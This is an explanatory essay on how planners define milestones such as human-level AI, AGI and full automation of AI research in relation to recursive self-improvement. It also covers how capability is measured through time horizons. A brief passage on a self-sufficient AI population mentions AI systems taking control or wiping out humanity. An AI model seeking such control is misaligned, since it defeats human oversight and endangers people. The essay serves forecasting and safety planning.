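# Human-level AI and other capability milestones in planning for self-improving AI

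## Human-level AI, self-improvement and why planners set milestones

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which is in turn better at making AI. The two ideas have been linked since the 1960s, when the best-known early argument for runaway self-improvement started with a machine that could outdo people at everything. Planners have mostly continued to link them. They estimate the year in which human-level AI will arrive, try to build it, or commit to adopting certain precautions once it exists.

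A milestone is a stated level of capability that serves planning in one of these ways. "Human-level AI" is probably the most familiar, but it is vague. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, defines it as any AI that can solve most of the cognitive problems an average human can solve. According to the same article, AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks while it is still weaker than people at others. If so, there will be no single day when AI reaches human level at everything. Planners who count different tasks, or compare AI with different people, can date the same milestone years apart. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system with at least human-level general competence, is vague for the same reasons.

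### The parts of an AI system

A leading AI system in 2026 is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text or computer code one small piece at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set through training. They start with random values and run the network over an enormous body of text. At each point, they compare its prediction of the next piece with the actual one, then adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Post-training adjusts the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that a person or an automatic check judges to be good. Developers increasingly seek improvements through post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

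The weights normally stay fixed once training ends. A scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold for programming work might show the model a folder of files, run the code it writes, return the error messages and let it try again. Developers can change a scaffold without retraining the model. A successor is a new model that an existing AI helped to design or train.

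*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts existing self-improving systems by the layer they modify: the prompt (the text given to the model), the store of memories and skills, the weights, or the code of the scaffold. The layers differ greatly in how much they cost to change and how much of the system a change can affect. A new prompt costs almost nothing and leaves the underlying model unchanged. A successor model is expensive, but its makers can change anything, including the training data, the learning procedure and the layout of the network.

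AI self-improvement can mean a program rewriting itself, but much of what people mean by it is one generation of models doing some of the work on the next. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026) think the effects would be largest if AI could do all of AI research, but they allow for partial forms, such as a model that makes or selects training data for its successor. They consider it plausible that this is already happening.

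The same report has a figure that bears on how capable an AI must be to contribute. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen roughly threefold a year, and Genewein and colleagues put this down largely to many incremental changes that add up, with rare breakthroughs playing a smaller part. If human researchers make much of their progress by small adjustments, an AI that is good only at finding small adjustments could supply some of that progress while falling well short of people elsewhere. (Whether its contribution would then feed on itself is a harder question.)

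### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher David Chalmers quotes them in *The Singularity* (2010) and fills in the reasoning between the steps, as follows.

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
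2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer than any person, and can design a machine more intelligent than the best that people can design.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine. It can therefore design something more intelligent than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that.

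Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make.

The argument uses human ability as the standard at each point. The machine in step 1 has passed the human level, and step 4 works only because human designers made that machine. Good's earlier paper, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), describes the starting point more concretely. Good thought the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, one could probably build the equal of a human baby at many times the expense, and the equal of "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The explosion would begin only then. Good guessed 1978 as the date, and acknowledged that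 machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it.

Newton is a high standard, but the argument needs a high standard. An average person cannot design an AI system, so neither could a machine that only equalled the average person at everything. Chalmers's restatement addresses this by distinguishing three levels: AI, at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports only the step from AI+ to AI++. For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers expects that with more work, the method that produced the first system, such as a learning algorithm, will probably produce a more intelligent one.

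The repetition is the step that needs most defence. It assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. This could be false. A 10% gain in one generation might yield 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after, and if that pattern continued, intelligence would never rise far above its starting level. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not rule this out.

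Step 1 also assumes more than the argument needs. Good's machine surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities, which guarantees that it surpasses them at designing machines, but the argument uses only that one ability. Steps 3 to 5 would work equally well with a machine that could design better machines but was hopeless at law, medicine and conversation.

### Seed AI

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described a seed AI as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He argued that a seed AI could begin to improve on its programmers' work before it was fully equivalent to humans.

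Yudkowsky compares AI to an optimising compiler, a program that turns human-written code into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster. A compiler doesn't understand the code, and a skilled programmer may still beat it on a short, critical passage. But it is fast and doesn't get bored, so it can put far more effort into every line than a person would, and programmers now mostly leave the job to it. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently advanced AI to have the same sort of advantage at higher levels of design, especially if its builders gave it a specialised faculty for perceiving code, like the one people have for perceiving visual scenes. He also thought people were not very good programmers, which would make them easier to surpass.

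The paper divides the handover from programmers to AI into stages. At first the AI contributes no more than an ordinary compiler would. Then it improves a few of its own components, but not enough to speed up the project noticeably. Later it does a significant portion of the labour, while almost all progress still comes from the programmers' creativity. In the last stage before parity, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more working time. The AI then reaches parity and later surpasses the programmers. Because the stages are defined by who does the work on the AI, a planner could place a system on this scale without knowing whether it can do unrelated tasks, such as passing a bar exam.

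Yudkowsky accordingly dismissed the usual milestone, human equivalence, as "a chimera". He argued that machines and brains have different strengths, so there is no reason to expect an AI to have the same balance of abilities as a human, or to expect progress to pause at the human level. His point about uneven abilities has held up well so far. According to heise online, the International AI Safety Report describes general-purpose models that excel in complex contexts but fail at counting objects.

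Yudkowsky argues that the seed AI approach helps only once the AI has some intelligence to use, and that strong effects come only after it has achieved significant general intelligence. In the early stages, the programmers do nearly everything. He was therefore not claiming that a narrow program can bootstrap itself from nothing, though he allowed for a slight possibility in theory because evolution produced general intelligence without possessing any. Later definitions differ on whether a seed AI must be an AGI. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site where many of these ideas developed, defines it as a kind of AGI, though one that would probably start with minimal intelligence. AISafety.info's definition requires only enough AI programming ability to set off the process, so the system might not have to qualify as AGI. All of these accounts require an AI that can begin improving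 its own design, which is a different requirement from matching human abilities in general.

Chalmers, who builds on Good's argument, concedes most of this. He accepts that the path to superintelligence need not, in principle, start at the human level, and that programming ability could replace intelligence in the argument, provided that better programmers can create better programmers in turn. But he considers humans the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence, and in 2010 it was not obvious to him that anything less intelligent could do it.

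### What a milestone is for

Whether any of this counts against "human-level AI" as a milestone depends on how the planner uses it. It can serve as a forecast target, an event whose date people try to estimate, as Good did with 1978. Forecasters need an event that they would all recognise and that is important enough to date. It can also serve as a research goal. Genewein and colleagues describe human-level AGI as a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations over the next decade. A goal can stay fairly loose, since the people pursuing it can refine it as they go. Finally, it can serve as a trigger for precautions. A milestone used this way is a threshold, and it has to come early enough for the precautions to be in place before anyone needs them.

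A definition that suits one of these uses can fail badly at another. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky uses the example of a toll bridge. A planner estimating revenue cautiously assumes that half the expected number of people will cross, while an engineer designing the bridge cautiously assumes ten times the expected number, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks. Both assumptions are conservative, but a bridge designed for the first would fall down. For AI, a cautious forecaster assumes that self-improvement cannot take off until a system is nearly equivalent to a human, while a cautious safety engineer assumes that self-modifying systems without general intelligence could start the process.

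Suppose a company promises extra security once its AI can do nearly any job as well as a professional. That milestone is a reasonable forecast target, but it could come too late as a trigger, because a model that was excellent at designing and training successors but mediocre at most other work would never meet it. Setting the threshold as low as possible doesn't solve the problem, since "any AI that improves software" would include optimising compilers, which have existed for decades. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that in safety design one can always choose assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. He decides which scenarios to prepare for by weighing the stakes as well as the probabilities, which is sensible but doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

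Anyone setting a milestone like "human-level AI" faces two questions. The first is how to define it precisely enough to use, which means specifying which people, which tasks and at what cost. The second is whether self-improvement becomes feasible at that point. It may begin below human level, as in the case of seed AI. Human level may also not be enough. J. S. Hall observes that if people can eventually build an AI equal to themselves, that AI could build its own equal too, but this doesn't mean that either could keep improving without limit.

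The idea of a threshold that isn't defined by human parity is older than Good's argument. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began studying machines that build other machines, and concluded that there must be a critical size of "complication". Below it, each machine can make only something simpler than itself. Above it, a machine can make others more complex than itself, and the process can become explosive. Zhang and colleagues propose a counterpart for language models, which they call introspection, meaning a system's capacity to simulate its own operations and work out what to modify. They judge that current models have it only in part, and that virtually all of today's self-improving systems raise their performance within a fixed framework without improving their capacity to improve. Their threshold rests on an analogy, and nobody has a measure that would show when a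 model had crossed it. But as a candidate milestone it is more specific than a general comparison with people, because it identifies an ability that self-improvement might need.

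## Choosing what "human-level" is compared with

People who call an AI "human-level" compare it with very different things. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, mean different things by AGI. Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His "full AGI" comes later and covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Hassabis uses "AGI" only for something at least as demanding as Legg's full AGI. In January 2026 remarks quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he said an AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, up to Einstein's in physics and Mozart's in music,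 as well as physical skill. A system could reach minimal AGI years before it met Hassabis's definition.

### Which people

The ordinary adult is the natural first choice. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on LessWrong, defends this choice by arguing that people are the standard examples of general intelligence, so a test that nearly everyone would fail must be testing something else. Nobody has world-class ability in everything, so a definition like Hassabis's may exclude everyone who has ever lived. The post also calls it a sleight of hand to present AGI as a human-level milestone and then say it is distant because current models miss a standard that almost no human meets.

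Ordinary adults are bad at most skilled work. Few can program at all, so a system could beat the median adult at programming and still be useless to an employer. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, avoid this problem by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. They would compare its English writing, for example, with that of literate and fluent adults. This makes the standard much higher for specialised work but hardly changes it for everyday tasks, since nearly everyone has the everyday skills.

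Two other papers use comparison groups that fall somewhere in between. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma, in American terms). The sample is meant to capture both the full range of human ability and the knowledge that real-world tasks require, which people mostly acquire by adulthood and through schooling. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Its standard is higher than that phrase implies, because a perfect score on its test requires mastery of every area covered, and many graduates would fall short.

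Planners who care about self-improvement have a reason to choose an even higher standard, because Good's argument depends on a machine that is better at designing machines than the experts who designed it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND, includes a definition of "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system could certainly do AI research, but a system that is good enough at research alone might arrive long before then.

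The answer also changes when AI is compared with a group of people. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation credits the average individual with 60% and a panel of at least two people with 100%. A model that scores 80% is therefore above human level if compared with the average individual, but below it if compared with the panel. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude groups from their definition of general intelligence. They don't require an AI to match the pooled knowledge of all well-educated people, and they distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level AI". That is reasonable for such a definition, but most AI research is the work of whole laboratories, so a planner may care more about whether a laboratory could keep going without its staff than about whether a model equals any one of them.

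### Which tasks

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". This would measure AI progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that AI programs could do acceptably. The test is attractive because employers already judge whether someone does a job acceptably, so it requires no theory of intelligence. It includes physical work, because many jobs are physical. Nilsson argued for general systems that could learn jobs as people do, rather than a special-purpose machine for each job.

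OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition ignores how the system works inside, but they point out that some signs of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They also worry that an economic definition requires deployment, which law or custom might prevent even if the system is capable. They think a demonstration that it could do the job should be enough. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered counting a system as AGI if it can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject money as a measure altogether, pointing out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

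Surveys of AI researchers have asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term with more than one definition. Sarma and colleagues give two. The first, taken from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, requires machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The second, from the survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2025, requires unaided machines to accomplish *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second bar is far higher, so readers need to know which definition an HLMI forecast uses.

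Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the median answers for the two milestones were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, which they say full automation of labour requires. That seems mistaken, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. (Language models wrote most of the RAND report's first draft, which its human authors then checked.) It's more likely that imagining a whole occupation reminds people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.

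Physical work is the largest single item that a definition can include or leave out. Morris and colleagues leave it out because robotics lags behind other abilities, although they allow that a system might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and motors. Marcus, by contrast, includes working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen among his five proposed challenges for AGI. For self-improvement, the choice depends on what the AI is supposed to improve, since building a chip factory requires physical work and rewriting training code does not.

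Morris and colleagues require a general system to handle what they call metacognitive tasks, mainly learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, so they don't consider a system general enough if it can't learn new tasks, however many it already performs.

Even with an agreed list of tasks, someone must decide how much of it is enough. Morris and colleagues decline to name a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, since individual people also have gaps. Legg suggests a more practical test in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Testers would assemble a broad range of cognitive tasks, check that the machine matches human performance on all of them, and then try to invent new tasks on which it falls short. If they can't find any after some effort, the machine is an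 AGI for all practical purposes. No one can list everything people can do, and this test doesn't require it, but the result depends on how hard the testers try. Legg's wording has also changed. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus quotes a version that requires better than typical human performance on virtually all such tasks, and objects that this dramatically moves the goalposts from a definition the two had discussed publicly the year before.

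### Cost, speed, reliability and tools

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost. A system that writes a legal memo as well as a lawyer, but uses $10,000 of computing where the lawyer charges $1,000, meets the first definition but not the second. The first is useful for tracking what is technically possible, and the second for identifying when employers have a reason to switch. Legg made a similar distinction, saying that AGI might exist soon but that practical deployment could be decades away, partly because the cost has to come down (ITPro Today, *DeepMind Co-founder*, 2024).

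The human-cost version probably sets the threshold too late for someone worried about self-improvement. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, and a company might pay several times a researcher's salary for research that finishes in a tenth of the time. Companies could therefore begin using AI for research well before it is cheaper than people.

It is less clear whether speed should count as an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues include it as one of their ten domains of ability. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want evaluators to measure it in every evaluation, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours.

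Comparisons with humans often don't state how reliable the AI must be, and this can change whether it counts as human-level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that leading language models were already AGIs because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues answer that a model that can write code and do mathematics, but not dependably, is not yet general enough. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the job, it completes a hundred-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

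Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its scaffold, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because people will use the whole system anyway. They admit that this makes the same model "more intelligent" when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of historical memory also stops testing memory once the system can search the internet. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

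Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious. They use the term "capability contortions" to describe a strength compensating for a weakness, such as giving a model a huge text every session because it cannot store what it learned in the last one. They think this workaround is inefficient and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The whole-system approach is safer for planners, but it means that a milestone can arrive without a new model, because a developer can improve a scaffold in an afternoon.

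### Levels and scores

Some researchers have tried to replace the single bar with a scale. Morris and colleagues rate systems on performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "no AI". An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Systems are also either narrow or general, and a general system must reach its performance level on *most* cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. In 2023, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. They think Competent AGI comes closest to what most earlier authors meant by AGI, and that OpenAI's definition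 fits Virtuoso AGI better.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), propose five degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, they criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as binary, and their degrees reflect how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Intermediate degrees matter for self-improvement because a system that can do everything AI research involves, but little else, is broader than AlphaFold and less general than a person.

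Hendrycks and colleagues calculate a numerical score from ten domains of ability, each worth 10%. They derive the domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built over a century by analysing which test results rise and fall together. Three domains depend heavily on schooling: mathematics, literacy and general knowledge. Three concern memory: holding information in mind while using it, storing new information for the long term, and retrieving it later. The other four are reasoning about unfamiliar problems, handling images, handling sound, and speed.

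For each domain, they specify tasks that people can grade by hand, such as recalling a conversation from the day before. They don't tie the score to a fixed set of questions, because developers can train on those. The drawback is that two graders may disagree.

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 7 for reasoning. It got 3 for speed and 4 for memory retrieval, no better than GPT-4, and like GPT-4 it got zero for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

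The total is a plain sum, so strength in one domain can make up for failure in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could score 9 points for quick processing while unable to retain anything, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem, warning that an AI scoring 90% with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average with a measure that accounts for balance. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, uses a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, so one very low score greatly lowers the overall result.

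The geometric mean has its own problems. With equal weights, the geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, because one of them is zero. If its memory storage score rose from 0 to 1 out of 10, the plain score would rise from 57% to 58%, while the geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 49%. Neither is a good description of a slight improvement in memory. Chojecki's scale is also less useful for planning because it builds self-improvement into the definition of AGI, through an axis for self-revision and a coefficient for how much capability a system gains per unit of resources it chooses to spend. A planner who adopts it can no longer ask whether self-improvement begins before AGI, because the definition partly settles the question.

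Burnell and colleagues emphasize a profile. They list ten faculties, somewhat different from the ten domains above (theirs include attention, metacognition and social cognition), and propose reporting the percentage of people in the sample whom the system outperforms on each. A system below the median in even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world work. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how closely each faculty relates to practical performance. I expect a profile to be more informative than a total for almost any decision, but a rule also needs a cut-off, which a profile doesn't provide.

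### Milestones that drop general parity

The AI researcher Richard Ngo keeps the comparison with people but adds a time limit. Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI can outdo experts who must answer almost at once, and a one-month AGI can outdo experts who have a month. This turns a yes-or-no question into a scale on which memory and reliability count for more as *t* grows. (Measurements of time horizons use a related idea, on a narrower range of tasks.)

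The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, which Ajeya Cotra edits, suggested a different milestone in January 2026: a completely self-sufficient AI population. This means a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power stations and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This milestone leaves less room for interpretation than phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks", because people have to picture specific work, such as robots mining quartz and repairing power lines. It covers physical work and requires actual deployment. If a company has AI that could run a power station but still employs people to do it, the milestone has not been reached.

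This milestone is a clear and important forecast target, because AI that wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But it comes very late as a signal for precautions. The same post warns against waiting for it, since AI systems might take control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

Another milestone drops everything except the work that makes AI better. A later post in Planned Obsolescence defines full automation of AI research and development as follows. Take whichever AI company is in the lead and suppose that it fired all its technical staff. If its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, AI has fully automated the research. The post calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and sets it among three less arbitrary points:

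- **Adequacy** is the first point at which AI could make any progress at all without people. Farm machinery has never reached it. Tractors add enormously to the harvest, but without farmers they would stand idle in the fields.
- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people would.
- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the people would speed progress up, as it now would in chess.

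The losses from removing people and from removing AI need not add up to 100%, because people and AI make each other more productive. If a laboratory would lose 70% of its pace without its staff and 80% without its AI, it has reached parity but is far from the 25% mark, which the post places somewhat beyond parity. The post also notes that AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since no company would hand its research to AI that could barely keep it going.

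No company will dismiss its researchers to test this definition, so someone has to estimate how much losing them would slow its progress. The answer also depends on how many copies of the AI the company can afford to run, so it reflects the company as well as the model. But the definition measures something directly relevant to self-improvement, and it doesn't require the AI to be good at law or cooking. Hendrycks and colleagues also separate the ability to do AI research from general ability. They define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out the whole of AI research and development without human input, and list it among the kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI.

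The post adds that anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple the estimate by switching definitions.

### Whether uneven abilities make the term useless

*Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a post on a discussion forum, recommends giving up the phrase. It argues that there is no human level for a machine to reach, because people vary widely in intelligence and intelligence has many dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is already superhuman at arithmetic. An AI could be dangerous without being able to compose music, but people who are waiting for it to reach human level may dismiss a specialised ability because the AI lacks other, irrelevant ones. The post adds that some people don't count an ability until the AI beats the best human experts, though by that standard no human has human-level intelligence either.

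Several commenters defended the term. One uses it to mean roughly the 10th to the 100th percentile of human ability at the tasks under discussion, so a bot that beats most players of the board game Diplomacy is human-level at Diplomacy. The same commenter finds the term useful for hypothetical systems that are neither obviously below nor obviously above people across a broad range of abilities, but grants that such systems may never exist. The post's author replied to another commenter that being smarter than 50% of humanity doesn't seem to mark any jump in risk compared with some slightly different percentage.

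I think the author has the better argument about risk, but a vague milestone can still be useful for other things. Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios. Military planners work out responses to plausible, serious contingencies, such as a war, without first agreeing on the odds. For that kind of planning, "What would this agency do if AI could perform most office work in five years?" is a good enough prompt, and debating percentiles would add little. A shared label also lets people who disagree about details prepare for the same broad possibility.

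The same vagueness is harmful in a rule. If a company must tighten its security when AI reaches human level, it can point to any task AI still does poorly and argue that the rule does not yet apply. Sarma and colleagues seem to accept this, since they ask for concrete triggers tied to observable signs, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company builds a system called Larch, with the following properties.

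- **Breadth:** On a large set of cognitive tasks, it equals or beats the median skilled adult on 88%. It could do 40% of existing jobs acceptably, and it has no robot body.
- **Task length:** It beats most experts on 80% of tasks when they have an hour, but on only 35% when they have a month.
- **Errors:** It makes serious mistakes in 2% of short tasks, against 3% for professionals, and in 30% of month-long projects, against 10%.
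- **Cost:** An average task uses $90 of computing, where a person would cost $60.
- **AGI score:** It earns 80% on the ten-domain test, with zero for long-term memory storage.
- **AI research:** If the company fired its technical staff, progress would slow by 20%.

| Definition | Larch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employment test | 40% | Many jobs are physical or need long memory |
| Human-level on most cognitive tasks, at any cost | Passes | 88% of tasks |
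| Human-level on most cognitive tasks, at human cost | Fails | $90 against $60 |
| HLMI, "most professions" | Fails | 40% of jobs |
| HLMI, "every task" | Fails | 12% of cognitive tasks remain, and it costs more |
| Full automation of labour | Fails | 60% of jobs remain |
| Competent AGI | Unclear | 88% is "most", but perhaps not enough, and Larch can't retain new skills |
| Ten-domain AGI score of 100% | Fails | 80% |
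| Minimal AGI | Fails | Most people can remember last week's meeting |
| One-hour AGI | Passes | Beats most experts on 80% of tasks |
| One-month AGI | Fails | Beats most experts on 35% of tasks |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Fails | It can't maintain its own hardware |
| Full automation of AI research | Passes | 20% slowdown, under the 25% limit |

Some of these verdicts could easily change. If the price of computing halved, Larch would pass at human cost without any improvement in its abilities. Its memory score might rise if its developers gave it a file for notes and the testers counted the file as part of the system. If the estimated slowdown were 30% instead of 20%, Larch would fail the last test, even though the company's situation would be almost the same.

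The example may be least realistic in combining no long-term memory with nearly complete automation of research. Research projects last for months, and if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about workarounds, a system like Larch would lose track of the work. But many copies that left each other good notes might be able to finish it. In that case the company could dismiss its researchers and keep four-fifths of its pace, while a planner waiting for minimal AGI, or for either version of HLMI, would see no reason to act.

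## Measuring how close a system is

Unlike Larch's properties, which were given in the example, a real system's properties have to be measured. A planner can define a milestone precisely and still not know whether any model meets it. The most often cited measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025.

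### Calculating a time horizon

METR has a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To rate a task's difficulty, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is four hours. The ordinary average is 4.7 hours, because it gives the slowest person more weight. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses estimates instead.

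These professionals average about five years' experience but are new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

The AI then attempts each task six times, working inside a scaffold. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. It measures task length on a logarithmic scale, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from eight to sixteen. One way to write the curve is

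p = 1 / (1 + e^(s × log₂(t/h)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and s is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is exactly one half. That is the point METR reads off.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and each halving of task length adds 0.6 (an illustrative slope) to the natural logarithm of its odds of success. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The task therefore has to be 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings shorter, which puts the 80% horizon at 12 / 2^2.31, or about 2.4 hours.

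| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 57 minutes |
| 99% | under 4 minutes |

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 1 instead of 0.6, it would be 4.6 hours, so two models with the same 50% horizon could differ by almost a factor of two in the length of the tasks that someone could reasonably leave to them. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

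The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time for which an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI's success rate on tasks of that length is about 50% on average, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so running it again would have helped only with the rest.

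METR also excludes work that divides easily into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system may be a long task, since each fix uncovers a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. If people can split some AI research into thousands of small, separate experiments, an AI with a short horizon could do a great deal of it, so horizons may understate how close self-improvement is.

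### The latest horizons

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons for successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

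On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a suite with much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

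The trend in these time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even if it comes from two or three people or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

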